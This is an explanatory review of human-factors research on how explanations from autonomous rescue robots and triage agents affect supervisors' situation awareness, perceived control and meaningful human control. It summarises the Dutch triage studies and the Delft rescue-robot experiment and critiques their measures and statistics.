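# Situation awareness and perceived control in human-robot teams: do explanations help supervisors keep an overview?

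## Supervising autonomous robots: awareness, explanations and the feeling of control

A human-robot team is at least one person and one robot working towards a common goal. People form such teams for work that is dangerous or covers too large an area for people alone, such as searching damaged buildings, fighting fires or inspecting mines. In many such teams, a person still steers the robot by remote control. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, reports that a Dutch fire brigade first used its remotely steered extinguishing robot in May 2025, at a fire in a large shop. The brigade would like a more autonomous robot, because steering gets harder in poor visibility and adds to the workload of busy firefighters.

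When a robot finds its own way, the person's job changes from driving to supervising. Here, a supervisor is someone who oversees one or more autonomous robots, with or without the power to intervene. Supervisors have to know what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this knowledge situation awareness. Engineers can make robots explain their behavior, hoping that explanations will improve this awareness and that supervisors who can predict a robot's behavior will feel more in control of it. The evidence is mixed. In a 2022 rescue experiment in Delft, explanations improved prediction but did not change the feeling of control.

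In a hypothetical rescue mission, a robot searches a collapsed office building while its supervisor sits outside at a screen. Of the four victims, a woman at the entrance and a man in the basement have critical injuries, while a boy in the lobby and an old man in the kitchen have light ones. Before the mission, in a step researchers call value elicitation, the supervisor gave the robot a priority list: critical injuries before light ones, then children before adults, then whoever is nearest. The robot has already carried the woman out. Now it drives through the lobby, past the boy, towards the basement.

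### Why supervisors lose track

People who hand a task to a machine tend to lose track of it, and they notice this when the machine fails and they have to take over. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley, whose account of situation awareness most of the experiments use, studied it with Esin Kiris in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then had the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

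Endsley and Kiris considered several causes for the loss of situation awareness. Watching for rare faults is tiring, and supervisors can become complacent when a machine has worked well for an hour. They also get different feedback. Someone driving the rescue robot by hand would notice a wheel slipping on rubble, while the supervisor sees an icon moving slowly across a map. Finally, the supervisor processes information passively, because she can watch the robot choose a route without thinking about the rooms, distances and injuries she would have to consider if she chose it herself. Endsley and Kiris judged this shift from active to passive processing the most likely cause of the loss in their experiment, and found that the loss depended heavily on how much control the person kept.

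An explanation on the screen can replace missing feedback, but it is much less clear that it makes supervisors less passive, since people can read passively too.

How much the supervisor has given up depends on the design. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber divided the work into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and carrying it out. A person or a computer can do each of these. In the collapsed building the robot does all four, and the supervisor has no part in the decisions once she has handed over her list.

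### Three levels of awareness, and how to score them

Endsley's model has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant elements of a situation, comprehension is understanding what they mean, and projection is predicting their near future. Suppose researchers stop the rescue just as the robot passes the boy, blank the supervisor's screen and ask one question for each level.

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
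|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which room is the robot in? | The lobby |
| Comprehension | Why did the robot not stop for the boy? | The man in the basement is critically injured, and injury outranks age on the list |
| Projection | Whom will the robot carry out after the man in the basement? | The boy |

Each correct answer earns one point, and three such stops give nine questions, three at each level. A supervisor who answers three perception questions, two comprehension questions and one projection question correctly scores 100, 67 and 33 per cent on those levels. Her overall situation awareness is the average, 67 per cent. A colleague who answers two of the three questions correctly at every level has the same overall score, though he predicts the robot correctly twice as often.

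Because the overall score averages the three levels, an explanation that raises projection by 30 percentage points and changes nothing else still raises the overall score by 10. A study that reports gains in both projection and overall awareness may therefore have counted one effect twice. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), which examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, advises against combining scores across levels for the test described below.

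Critics of the model quoted by Moens and colleagues have called situation awareness a mere label for a variety of mental activities, and have objected that three levels oversimplify processes that feed into each other. A rival account describes a cycle in which expectations guide what people look for, and what they find changes their expectations. The rescue scene lends some support to the objection about levels, because a supervisor who knows her priority list by heart could answer the projection question correctly without having seen where the robot is. Researchers still use the levels in experiments partly because they are easy to turn into questions with checkable answers.

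### Testing what people know and asking how aware they felt

In a freeze-probe test, researchers stop the task, hide the display and check participants' answers against the facts. Endsley devised the test, which is formally called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) measured situation awareness with a physical robot. Thirty people walked through a cluttered room laid out to resemble a search-and-rescue site while a robot dog went ahead and marked the stations where they had to work. Half of them saw the robot's position and planned path drawn onto the room through an augmented-reality headset, and the other half saw the same information on a phone. At three points the researchers paused the robot, turned the headset display white (the phone users wore headsets as well) and asked six questions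 with right or wrong answers, three about the robot and three about the surroundings. During one pause, people had to say whether the robot was in the other half of the room, whether they or the robot were closer to the next task, and which region the robot would go to next.

Compared with the phone, the glasses improved perception of the robot, but not comprehension, projection or awareness of the surroundings. The gain in perception came mainly from one question, about where the robot was relative to the participant, which 13 of 15 glasses users and 7 of 15 phone users answered correctly. People can therefore get better at locating a robot without getting better at predicting what it will do, which is a reason to score the levels separately.

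Freeze-probe tests have the best record of any awareness measure. Moens and colleagues report that the tests detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used the test as intended. The evidence that the tests are valid comes from Endsley's own reviews, which is a slight concern, although those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers.

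The test can still mislead. A supervisor may know a great deal that the questions don't cover, and she has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question. Questions also direct her attention, so once the researchers have asked about the boy, she will probably keep an eye on him. For such reasons, the recommended procedure is to freeze the task at random moments, at least two or three times per scenario, and to ask some 10 to 15 questions each time. Qu and colleagues used fixed moments and six questions, and they concede that one of their robot questions was rather easy and that people could hear the robot nearby during another freeze. Nobody can use the method in a real rescue, where the task cannot stop.

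Self-rated awareness is far simpler to collect. The most common questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique or SART, comes after the task and covers three things: how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention the person had to give, and how well she understood what was going on. The usual formula is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

A supervisor who rates both her understanding and her supply of attention at 5 out of 7 scores 8 if she rates demand at 2, but 4 if she rates it at 6. Her rated understanding is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how demanding she found the mission.

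Self-ratings of awareness are also distorted in other ways. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, note that people remember a mission imperfectly, overgeneralise from it, and compare themselves with their own past experience rather than with what the mission required. People whose task went well may also rate their awareness highly even if it was poor.

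Self-ratings are a problem because people do not know what they have missed. Suppose the supervisor misremembers her list and believes that children come first. She watches the robot pass the boy and assumes that it has not detected him yet. She feels well informed and would rate herself highly, but she would fail both the comprehension and the projection question. Another supervisor might answer everything correctly but rate herself low because seeing the robot pass a child rattled her. Consistent with this, most of the studies comparing SART with tests of knowledge found no significant correlation. Moens and colleagues conclude that self-ratings mainly capture confidence. Confidence is worth measuring, since an overconfident supervisor has little reason to check the screen again, but it should not be used as a measure of knowledge.

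The robot-dog study provides weak evidence of the same split. Glasses users were somewhat more confident that they would notice unexpected changes around them (3.0 against 2.47 on a five-point scale, p = .09), but they did no better on any of the nine questions about the surroundings. Each group had only 15 people, and the difference in confidence was not significant at the usual threshold.

The choice of measure matters even more when researchers want to relate awareness to perceived control, which is how much a person feels in control of the robot and the task. Researchers also measure perceived control with a questionnaire or an interview, usually after the task. Someone who enjoyed the mission, or thinks it went well, may rate both their awareness and their control highly. The ratings will then correlate even if awareness contributed nothing to the feeling of control. Measuring awareness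 with freeze probes largely avoids this problem.

### How much awareness does a supervisor need?

Senaratne and colleagues argue that a higher score on either method is not necessarily better. They interviewed 16 people with repeated experience of working with robots, in settings from disaster response and apple picking to aircraft manufacturing, and all 16 agreed that the awareness they needed changed during a mission. Fifteen linked this change to how well the robot could act alone, 14 to how critical or difficult the task was, and eight to the number of robots per person. The rescue robot's supervisor can safely know very little about it while it rolls down a clear corridor, but she needs to know a lot if the ceiling shifts and blocks the way to the basement.

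On this view, what matters is the gap between the awareness a supervisor has and the awareness she needs at that moment. She may have incomplete or wrong information, or learn too late, or never, that the robot needs help. She may also know more than she needs, which does no immediate harm but uses up attention. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose. An explanation meant to raise awareness could therefore lower it if it arrives while the supervisor is busy with something else.

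The interviews are better evidence that the need for awareness varies than of how much awareness a given moment requires. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked in robotics research or engineering, and all were recalling missions rather than taking part in a test. The argument still affects how to read the experiments, because a projection score averaged over a whole mission gives equal weight to uneventful moments, such as the quiet corridor, and dangerous ones, such as the falling ceiling.

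### What a robot can disclose, and what it can explain

Verhagen distinguishes transparency, which discloses information about the robot, from explanation, which clarifies that information, usually by giving reasons. A robot that reports "I am in the lobby, on my way to the basement" is being transparent. If it adds that the man in the basement is critically injured, it has begun to explain. People often conflate the two, and usage varies. A well-known model of transparency for unmanned vehicles, for example, also includes reasons and predicted outcomes.

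Explanations come in several types. At the moment when it passes the boy, the robot could offer any of these:

- A consequential explanation states what will follow from the person's instructions: "With the priorities you gave me, I will carry out the man in the basement next, and then the boy."
- A counterfactual explanation states what the robot would have done had the instructions or the facts been different: "If you had put children first, I would be picking up the boy now."
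- A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one choice over another: "I am going to the man and not to the boy because the man's injuries are critical and the boy's are light."
- A feature attribution names the facts that influenced the decision: "Severity of injury decided this choice; age and distance did not."
- A confidence explanation states how certain the robot is that its decision is correct: "I am 80 per cent certain that going to the basement is the right decision."

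These sentences would help with different test questions. The consequential explanation directly answers the projection question. The contrastive one answers the comprehension question, but the supervisor must still work out who comes after the man in the basement. The feature attribution helps her predict only if she also remembers how the victims differ. The confidence explanation mainly helps her judge whether to check the robot's decision, and tells her little about what the robot will do. The claim that explanations improve awareness is therefore too loose to test unless it specifies the type of explanation and the level of awareness.

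According to Verhagen, fewer than one per cent of studies in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for explaining AI systems, test whether the explanations work for the people who receive them.

### Three things called control

In the simplest sense, control is the power to intervene, such as through a stop button, a way to reorder the victims, or a joystick for taking over. We can check whether a supervisor has this power by inspecting the system, without asking her.

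Perceived control is how much control a supervisor feels she has over the robot. Researchers might ask how strongly she agrees that she was in control. Her answer can differ from her actual power to intervene. She might feel in control because she has a stop button, unaware that it is disconnected, or feel helpless despite a working button because everything happens too fast. A closely related concept is the sense of agency, the feeling of causing events through one's own actions, which psychologists have studied with simple laboratory tasks.

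Meaningful human control is a requirement on the whole arrangement of people and machines. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the first response to ethical objections was to keep a human in the loop. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that involving a person does not make her effective, particularly if the system runs faster and at a larger scale than people can handle. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control.

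Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. The rescue robot meets it, at least in part, if it follows the supervisor's priorities and would act differently had those priorities or the victims' injuries been different. She does not have to be operating any controls. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classical control engineering, which looks at the causal link between controller and machine, whereas tracking concerns whether the machine's behaviour changes with its controller's reasons. The condition leaves open the moral question of whose reasons count. A paramedic might reject the supervisor's priorities, and could then agree with her on the definition of tracking but disagree about whether this robot satisfies it.

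The other condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person who designed it or works with it and who properly understands the moral significance of those actions. Philosophers have long used this idea to explain responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time and still be to blame for the crash, because the driver was responsible for the drinking. Similarly, a supervisor who wrote her priority list knowing that it could send the robot past an injured child can be responsible for that outcome even if she had no chance to intervene at the time. If she filled in the list as a formality, the outcome can't be traced back to her in this sense, and the condition is met only if a designer or commander did understand.

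Verhagen concludes that authority to override a robot is not enough for meaningful human control, because a person also has to understand the robot's behaviour and be aware of their own responsibility. Explanations could help with both. Feeling in control is different from having meaningful control, and researchers have started to compare the two. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares drivers' reports of their experience in partially automated cars with measures of their behaviour.

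### The hypothesis as a chain

The hope behind explaining robots can now be put more exactly: an explanation improves the supervisor's projection, and better projection raises her perceived control.

A test of whether explanations improve projection can be too easy. If a robot has just announced whom it will rescue next, a supervisor who correctly answers that question has shown only that they read and remembered the message. A better test would ask about something the robot has not announced, such as what it would do if it found a fifth victim.

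The step from projection to perceived control is more doubtful. Projection could plausibly help, because a supervisor who knows what is coming has time to object, is less likely to be startled when the robot passes the boy, and can recognise its behaviour as the result of her own list. But a railway passenger who knows the timetable can predict the train's movements very well without feeling that she is driving it. If the supervisor cannot change what the robot does, an accurate forecast may make her lack of control clearer to her.

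The step from better projection to greater perceived control is also hard to test. Researchers can randomly assign who receives explanations, but not who projects well. If both projection and perceived control go up, the explanation may have raised each of them separately, perhaps because a robot that talks seems more obedient. If perceived control does not go up, the effect may be too small for the study to detect. Suppose explanations raise projection by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of projection raises perceived control by 0.3. If explanations affect perceived control only through projection, the expected gain in perceived control is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 standard deviations. A study with two separate groups would need about 63 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain in projection at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and about 700 in each to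 have the same chance of detecting the gain in perceived control.

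## Medical triage with an artificial agent: when people felt in control and when they did not

The Delft rescue experiment took its hypothesis from a study of simulated medical triage. In November 2020, seven health professionals in the Netherlands triaged patients in a fictitious pandemic together with an artificial agent, a program that can give advice or make decisions itself. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes how their sense of control changed as researchers from TNO, a Dutch research institute, and Delft University of Technology handed more of the decisions to the agent. The study did not involve a robot, but a professional watching the agent assign the last intensive-care bed is in much the same position as the rescue robot's supervisor.

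### One task, three team designs

Each patient could go to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. The professionals saw each patient's symptom severity, fitness, age, profession and marital status. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited, so deciding slowly also did harm. The professionals rated the scenario's realism at about 76 out of 100, although two thought patients arrived too quickly.

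Everyone first triaged 16 patients alone and then 16 more under each of three team designs, always in this order:

- Advising: the agent recommends a treatment and shows the patient's estimated chance of survival under each option. The professional makes every decision.
- Dividing: the agent passes morally difficult cases to the professional and handles the rest. The professional can overrule this division.
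- Autonomous: the agent makes every decision, using values that the professional stated beforehand. The professional can watch and ask for explanations but cannot intervene.

The professionals supplied the values before the dividing round, in a questionnaire on whether age, profession, gender or having children should give a patient priority. The agent gave each patient 1, 2 or 3 points for mild, average or severe symptoms, and added or subtracted 0.25 for each priority the professional had stated. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 for the ward.

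Suppose a professional wants to favour people under 60 and medical staff. A 45-year-old nurse with average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, and a 70-year-old retired teacher with severe symptoms scores 3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.5. If only one intensive-care bed is left, the agent in the dividing design assigns both patients to the professional, while the agent in the autonomous design gives the bed to whichever patient comes first.

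No validated questionnaire existed for perceived control in such teams, so the researchers wrote eight statements for people to rate from 1 to 5. Two are about keeping an overview and feeling time pressure, and two are about whether the person's decisions divided the care well. The other four are closer to matters of conscience: feeling responsible for the patients, deciding where guidelines were inconclusive, making decisions one would not want to make in real life, and feeling uncomfortable about them. The researchers did not ask people to rate whether they felt in control. They used the ratings to start a conversation, and their findings about control come mainly from interviews and from what people said aloud while they worked. They also relied on people's own reports of whether they had an overview, and did not check these reports with freeze probes.

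### What the professionals said about control

When the agent only advised, the professionals found the work strenuous but felt adequately in control. Most said they could cope with the time pressure, partly thanks to the survival estimates. They also felt responsible for the patients' well-being. Four gave that statement the highest score and three the next highest, for a reported average of 4.58. Five of the seven ranked this design first.

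However, many participants changed their minds when the agent disagreed with them. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best," but the researchers had built the advice from the judgments of ten non-experts. In a similar simulation, Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, gave people either sound or biased advice. Their exploratory data suggest that people may not have enough control to correct an agent's bias. People can apparently make every decision and feel in control while the advice shapes much of the outcome.

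Dividing the patients made the work go faster, but most people lost their overview. Five professionals agreed, one of them completely, that it was difficult to keep track of patients and resources. Van der Waa and colleagues contrast these five with two who coped, although one of the seven had missed the round because of a technical fault. Keeping track was difficult because the agent and the professional drew on the same beds. If the agent sent one of its own patients to intensive care, the professional might have nowhere to put the next one, so people felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own. Three said explicitly that this often put them under so much pressure that they could not exercise adequate control. The two who coped had noticed that the agent followed their stated values, and they relied on it to handle its share.

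Most participants had lost track of part of the situation, but they knew they could take a patient back from the agent. All participants valued the power to overrule the agent and said that it added to their feeling of control. Perceived control therefore did not depend only on having an overview.

Average felt responsibility fell slightly in this round, from 4.58 to 4.16. The second average probably covers only the six people who completed the round. If so, the drop is equivalent to two or three people each moving down one step on the scale.

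In the autonomous design, all the professionals felt uncomfortable because they could not overrule the agent. One did "not feel part of a team" because they had no role in the decisions. Four said they had little motivation to supervise because the agent's pace caused stress and made them lose their overview. The professionals felt less responsible for the patients than in the other two designs. Six of the seven ranked this design last, and the other preferred it only if people could overrule the agent.

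Some professionals thought the agent had followed the values they gave it, so it may have partly met the tracking condition. But none of them experienced the value questionnaire as a way of exercising control, and they still felt they had no control over the agent.

### Explanations that people valued but rarely read

The agent offered explanations in every design, in the form of confidence explanations, feature attributions or contrastive explanations depending on the design. People seldom read them. One professional complained that "all that text took too much time to read" and asked for pictures. In the dividing design, two left patients with the agent without reading why it had taken them. During the autonomous round, another said that reading one explanation meant missing the decisions on three other patients.

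When the professional had to decide, reading the explanations took time as well as attention, and the patients deteriorated in the meantime. Trust made it easier to skip the explanations. One person thought the advice represented the opinion of other doctors and so saw no need to check the reasons. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect a wider problem, that people who trust an agent too much will not read the explanations meant to show them when to distrust it.

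Afterwards, all the professionals called the explanations useful, but they rated those in the advising design only 3.38 out of 5 on average, where 3 is neutral. The five people who read explanations in the autonomous round rated them 3.67 on average for helping them understand the causes of a decision. Two of the five had looked only when they disagreed with the agent, and the other three were generally curious.

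Favourable judgments in hindsight are weak evidence that an explanation informed anyone. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians in Vienna to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients within four hours. After each estimate, the physicians saw a computer's figure and could revise their own. One system showed only the figure, and the other added a chart of the factors supposedly behind it. Both used the same predefined survival figures, and the researchers generated the chart's values at random. The chart made no significant difference to how far the physicians moved towards the computer's figure (a median of 31 per cent of the way with the chart and 35 per cent without, p = .115). Months later, those who remembered the two systems gave a median trust rating of 7 out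 of 10 to the one with the chart and 4 to the one without.

In the Dutch study, all the professionals felt that they had learned more from watching the autonomous agent than from reading its explanations. This is plausible because the agent's rule was simple, with symptoms counting most, and someone who watches a dozen decisions sees it applied a dozen times. Each explanation covers only one patient, and reading it takes the supervisor's eyes off the others. But watching can leave the reason for a decision unclear. If the agent sends an elderly woman to the ward, she may have lost points for her age, or intensive care may have been full. The researchers did not ask participants to predict the agent's next decision, so the study did not measure how much they had learned from either source.

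### The delayed-control conjecture

The professionals had two ways of influencing the agent's work: they could take patients back from it, and they could state their values in advance. From the contrast between the two, van der Waa and colleagues developed a conjecture about how explanations might help:

1. Taking a patient back had an immediate effect, and people felt more in control when they could do it.
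2. Stating values had an effect only later, once the agent was triaging, and nobody felt in control because of it.
3. The feeling of control therefore depends on how soon people see the effects of what they have done.
4. Some tasks rule out immediate control, for instance because people cannot keep up. In such tasks the agent could explain what will follow from an instruction, perhaps by simulating its own behaviour.
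5. This consequential explanation might restore the feeling of control, and it would let people check whether the instruction will do what they intended.

With such an explanation, the rescue robot's supervisor would see an effect of her priority list before the robot had moved anyone.

The third step is the doubtful one, because the two kinds of influence differed in more than delay. People could change the allocation of patients during the work, but they could not change their stated values. In the autonomous round, the professionals complained that they could not overrule the agent. An explanation can help with this only if it comes while people can still change the instruction.

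The value questionnaire also gave people very little influence. A single priority moved a patient's score by 0.25, which was never enough by itself to move the patient to a different level of treatment. It could at most break a tie for a bed. This may be why the professionals felt they had little control through the questionnaire.

None of the professionals completed the cycle that the researchers had designed autonomous triage for, in which people watch the agent, revise their values and let it work again. They stated their values once, and the autonomous agent reused their answers from the dividing round. They might have felt much more in control if they had seen a revised instruction change the agent's behaviour. In *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, Zhang (2022) tested the conjecture in the Delft rescue experiment. Later studies of firefighting robots also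 used explanations of consequences.

Interviews are well suited to producing this kind of conjecture. They revealed, for example, that people kept watching the agent's patients because they and the agent drew on the same beds, which a rating of overview alone could not have shown. However, interviews with seven people provide little evidence of how common a reaction is. Even in a random sample, five out of seven people losing their overview would be compatible with anything from 29 to 96 per cent of all professionals losing theirs, and this sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through personal and professional networks.

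The fixed order also makes the designs harder to compare. Almost everyone had already triaged 48 patients when they reached the autonomous agent, and in the round just before it they could overrule the agent. Tiredness may have made the last design feel worse, and so may suddenly losing the power to overrule, which they had just been using. Practice would have made it feel better. The designs also differed in more than autonomy, and five people said that in the dividing round they missed having the statistics from the advising round.

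### A follow-up with 21 participants

In February 2021, TNO ran a larger version of the experiment with 21 people who had no medical background. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (van den Bosch, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Participants again worked alone first, then under the three designs in random order, which deals with the worst problem of the earlier comparison. Each round had 16 patients, three intensive-care beds and six ward beds.

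The researchers split meaningful human control into three measurable parts. They measured subjective control, their term for perceived control, with a questionnaire and by asking participants how content they were with four of the earlier triage decisions. Normative control means that the team's decisions comply with official guidelines, as judged by a medical expert with over 20 years of experience as an ambulance nurse. Moral control means that the decisions fit the participant's values about age, gender, marital status and profession.

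The questionnaire came from the 2021 study, but its statements now formed two separate measures. Those about overview, time pressure and the division of care measured subjective control, while those about responsibility, inconclusive guidelines, reluctance and discomfort formed a measure called moral load.

Subjective control did not differ significantly between the designs, or between them and working alone (χ² = 6.17 with three degrees of freedom, which corresponds to p ≈ .10). People's contentment with the decisions did not differ significantly either, though it was lowest for the autonomous agent. The paper's abstract states that participants could exercise more control when the agent advised or shared the work. Participants' ratings do not support this claim, so it has to rest on the results for compliance with the guidelines.

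Those results were clearer. Overall, 54 per cent of decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest when human and agent divided the patients, second highest when the agent advised, and lower when the agent acted autonomously or people worked alone. More patients also survived in the dividing and advising designs. The overall figure is low partly because beds were short and the expert judged each patient without considering how many were free. Compliance is also an indirect sign of control, as van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge, because a team can follow the guidelines without the person having made it do so.

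The measure of moral control failed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average fit between decisions and personal values ranged from −0.22 to 0.12 and could not be distinguished from zero. It was no better in the autonomous design, even though the researchers had programmed each participant's values into the agent. With nine beds for 16 patients, symptoms and shortages probably determined many of the decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame their value questionnaire, which asked people directly whether factors such as age should matter instead of making them choose between patients. If they are right, any machine that works from values stated in advance could follow a person's answers exactly and still make decisions that the person would reject.

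The follow-up supports the interview findings on involvement and responsibility. Moral load, which includes felt responsibility, was lower with the autonomous agent than in any other condition. Participants also liked that design least, and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved. Moral load did not differ significantly between the advising and dividing designs, so the follow-up does not support the small fall in responsibility from 4.58 to 4.16. However, a scale that combines four statements could easily miss a fall of that size.

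The two studies are hard to compare on perceived control. The professionals described large differences between the designs, while the 21 participants gave ratings that did not differ significantly. The sample was small, but the questionnaire is a bigger problem. A person watching the autonomous agent may have a clear overview, feel no time pressure because there is nothing to decide, and approve of how the agent divided the care. She would then score high on subjective control without having controlled anything during the task. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that people could agree with one of the statements on dividing care while feeling little or no control over the agent. Neither study asked people to rate directly how much control they felt they had.

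## Rescue robots that explain whom they will save next: better prediction, no greater feeling of control

In the Delft rescue experiment, participants watched a simulated robot carry victims out of a disaster area, then rated how strongly they agreed with the statement "I can feel control over the system". Zhang designed the experiment to test the delayed-control conjecture from the triage study. The hypothesis was that explanations would improve participants' projection, meaning their ability to predict what the robot would do next, and thereby increase their perceived control.

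Zhang recruited 34 people, most of them aged 18 to 24, on the Delft campus and through personal contacts. Seventeen supervised a robot that explained its choices, and the other 17 supervised one that did not. Zhang balanced the two groups on age, gender, education and experience with computer games.

### Ranking the priorities, then watching

Each participant played the leader of a rescue team. Before the robot set off, they ranked five characteristics of victims: gender, age, level of injury, how hard they were to reach and how hard they were to rescue. They also chose whom to put first on each one, such as women before men. The robot compared the victims on the top characteristic and used the next one only to break a tie.

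In the last round, for example, three people were waiting for rescue:

| Victim | Gender | Level of injury | Difficulty to reach | Difficulty to rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbie, 82 | Man | Middle | Middle | Low |
| Lena, 69 | Woman | Middle | High | High |
| Simone, 66 | Woman | Low | High | Low |

For example, a participant's ranking might start with injury (worst first), then difficulty to reach (easiest first), then gender (women first). Robbie and Lena are equally badly injured, and worse than Simone. Robbie is easier to reach than Lena, so the robot goes to him. If the participant had ranked gender above difficulty to reach, the robot would have gone to Lena.

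Each explanation had a consequential and a counterfactual part. In the general version that participants saw afterwards, the consequential part ends with "I will rescue victimA because of characteristicA". The counterfactual part describes the robot's choice if the participant had swapped two characteristics: "my decision would have been rescuing victimB rather than victimA". For the participant above, the message would read roughly: "Based on your priorities, if I have to choose between Robbie and Lena, I will rescue Robbie because of the difficulty to reach. If you had swapped difficulty to reach and gender, I would have rescued Lena."

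The robot rescued three victims in each of three rounds, and the explanation changed as the set of waiting victims changed. Participants set their priorities once, at the start, and then could only watch, without being able to revise those priorities or redirect the robot.

Participants without explanations still had their own ranking on the screen, and they could see a victim's details by moving the mouse over the victim. In principle, they could work out whom the robot would rescue next, whereas the other group could read the answer. Both groups therefore had transparency in the sense used earlier.

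### A firefighter's advice and a pilot that was too easy

Zhang chose the combined explanation after a half-hour session with one part-time firefighter, who had years of experience in urban search and rescue. The firefighter ranked five versions of an explanation on seven statements. The combined version ranked first on four, including those about predicting the robot and feeling in control. It ranked last on ease of understanding, where the plain consequential explanation ranked first.

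The firefighter judged written examples without having to watch a robot at the same time, so longer explanations were very little extra burden. The ranking also could not show whether any of the explanations would work better than no explanation.

Zhang had planned to use distance as a characteristic but replaced it with "difficulty to reach" on the firefighter's advice, because obstacles can make a nearby victim hard to get to. The firefighter also thought that explanations would help a team leader more during a mission than after it.

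Two people from each condition then tried out the task. All four answered every perception question correctly, so explanations could not have improved the score. Zhang made the task harder by speeding up the robot, adding a fourth victim to the first two rounds and hiding the victims' details until people moved the mouse over them. Participants could also no longer check the screen between the pause and the questions, except for ten seconds in the last round.

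These changes may have gone too far. In the main experiment the two groups averaged only 30 and 41 out of 100 on overall awareness, and some participants no longer had time to read the explanations.

### Better projection, unchanged control

Zhang tested situation awareness with freeze probes, pausing the task once per round. For perceived control, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5 at the end. In substance, they were:

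- Keeping an overview of the whole task was simple.
- I felt responsible for the victims' well-being.
- I was comfortable with all the decisions.
- The robot's choice of victim matched what I thought.
- I could feel control over the system.

The average of the five ratings is the control score.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference (approximate 95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
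| Projection (0–100) | 26.5 | 40.2 | +13.7 (2 to 26) | .036 |
| Overall awareness (0–100) | 30.4 | 41.0 | +10.6 (1 to 20) | .029 |
| Perceived control (1–5) | 3.12 | 3.10 | −0.02 (−0.45 to +0.41) | .869 |

The intervals are calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Zhang reports. They show that the gains in awareness could be large or close to zero. Zhang compared the groups on five scores (the three levels, overall awareness and control), which raises the chance of a false positive. A strict correction for five tests would lower the significance threshold from .05 to .01, and neither gain would then be statistically significant.

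Projection accounts for less than half of the gain in overall awareness, because 13.7 extra points on one level add about 4.6 points to the average of three. The other 6 points must come from perception and comprehension, although Zhang reports no significant difference on either. The overall result also depends more on the method of analysis than the projection result does. When Zhang used explanations and gaming frequency together to predict the scores, explanations still significantly predicted projection (p = .039) but not overall awareness.

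Both groups rated their control close to 3 on average, the neutral midpoint. Across all 34 participants, though, people who reported more control also tended to score higher on projection (rs = .42) and on overall awareness (rs = .50). In these rank correlations, 0 means no relationship and 1 means that people rank in the same order on both measures. The sample is small, so these estimates are imprecise, and the true correlation with projection could plausibly be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.65.

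Zhang also used a regression to predict the control score from the three awareness levels, gaming frequency and whether people had received explanations. Together these explained about 28 per cent of the variation in control (adjusted R² = .276). Only projection contributed significantly. Each additional 10 points of projection went with a control score 0.17 points higher.

The 11 people who played computer games at least several times a week had a higher control score than the 23 who played less (3.44 against 2.96, p = .014). They also found it easier to keep an overview. Zhang suggests that gamers are more used to cooperating, or that they process information better under time pressure and so get more out of explanations. But gaming did not add significantly to the regression once projection and the other predictors were included.

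A later thesis from the same group gives the second suggestion little support. In *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation*, Zhou (2023) had 42 people work with two rescue agents, one of which gave more detailed explanations. Neither gaming expertise nor the amount of detail had a significant effect on workload, trust, performance or satisfaction with the explanations. Zhou did not measure perceived control, so the difference in Zhang's experiment may still be real.

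### Unread text and no way to intervene

Interviews after the task suggest two reasons why explanations did not make people feel more in control: people did not read all of them, and they could not act on what they did read.

Four participants said they sometimes missed some of the information. Some people in the explanation group skipped the counterfactual part, which came second. One complained that "the explanations part was so far from the robot" that looking back and forth took a lot of time. The firefighter's low ranking for ease of understanding seems to have been an early sign of these problems. Zhang recommends shorter explanations with more pictures and a better place on the screen.

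Zhou's participants leaned the same way. Half preferred the agent that explained less, a third had no preference and a sixth preferred the one that explained more. This evidence is weaker than it looks because 12 of the 28 people who gave reasons mentioned something other than the explanations, such as one robot seeming smarter.

Six of Zhang's participants felt too little involved in the task. One said, "All I could do was to observe the robot's actions," and also wanted to be able to override its choice of victim. The triage professionals had made the same complaint about the autonomous agent. Verhagen, who co-supervised the thesis, later found that people seem to prefer being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy.

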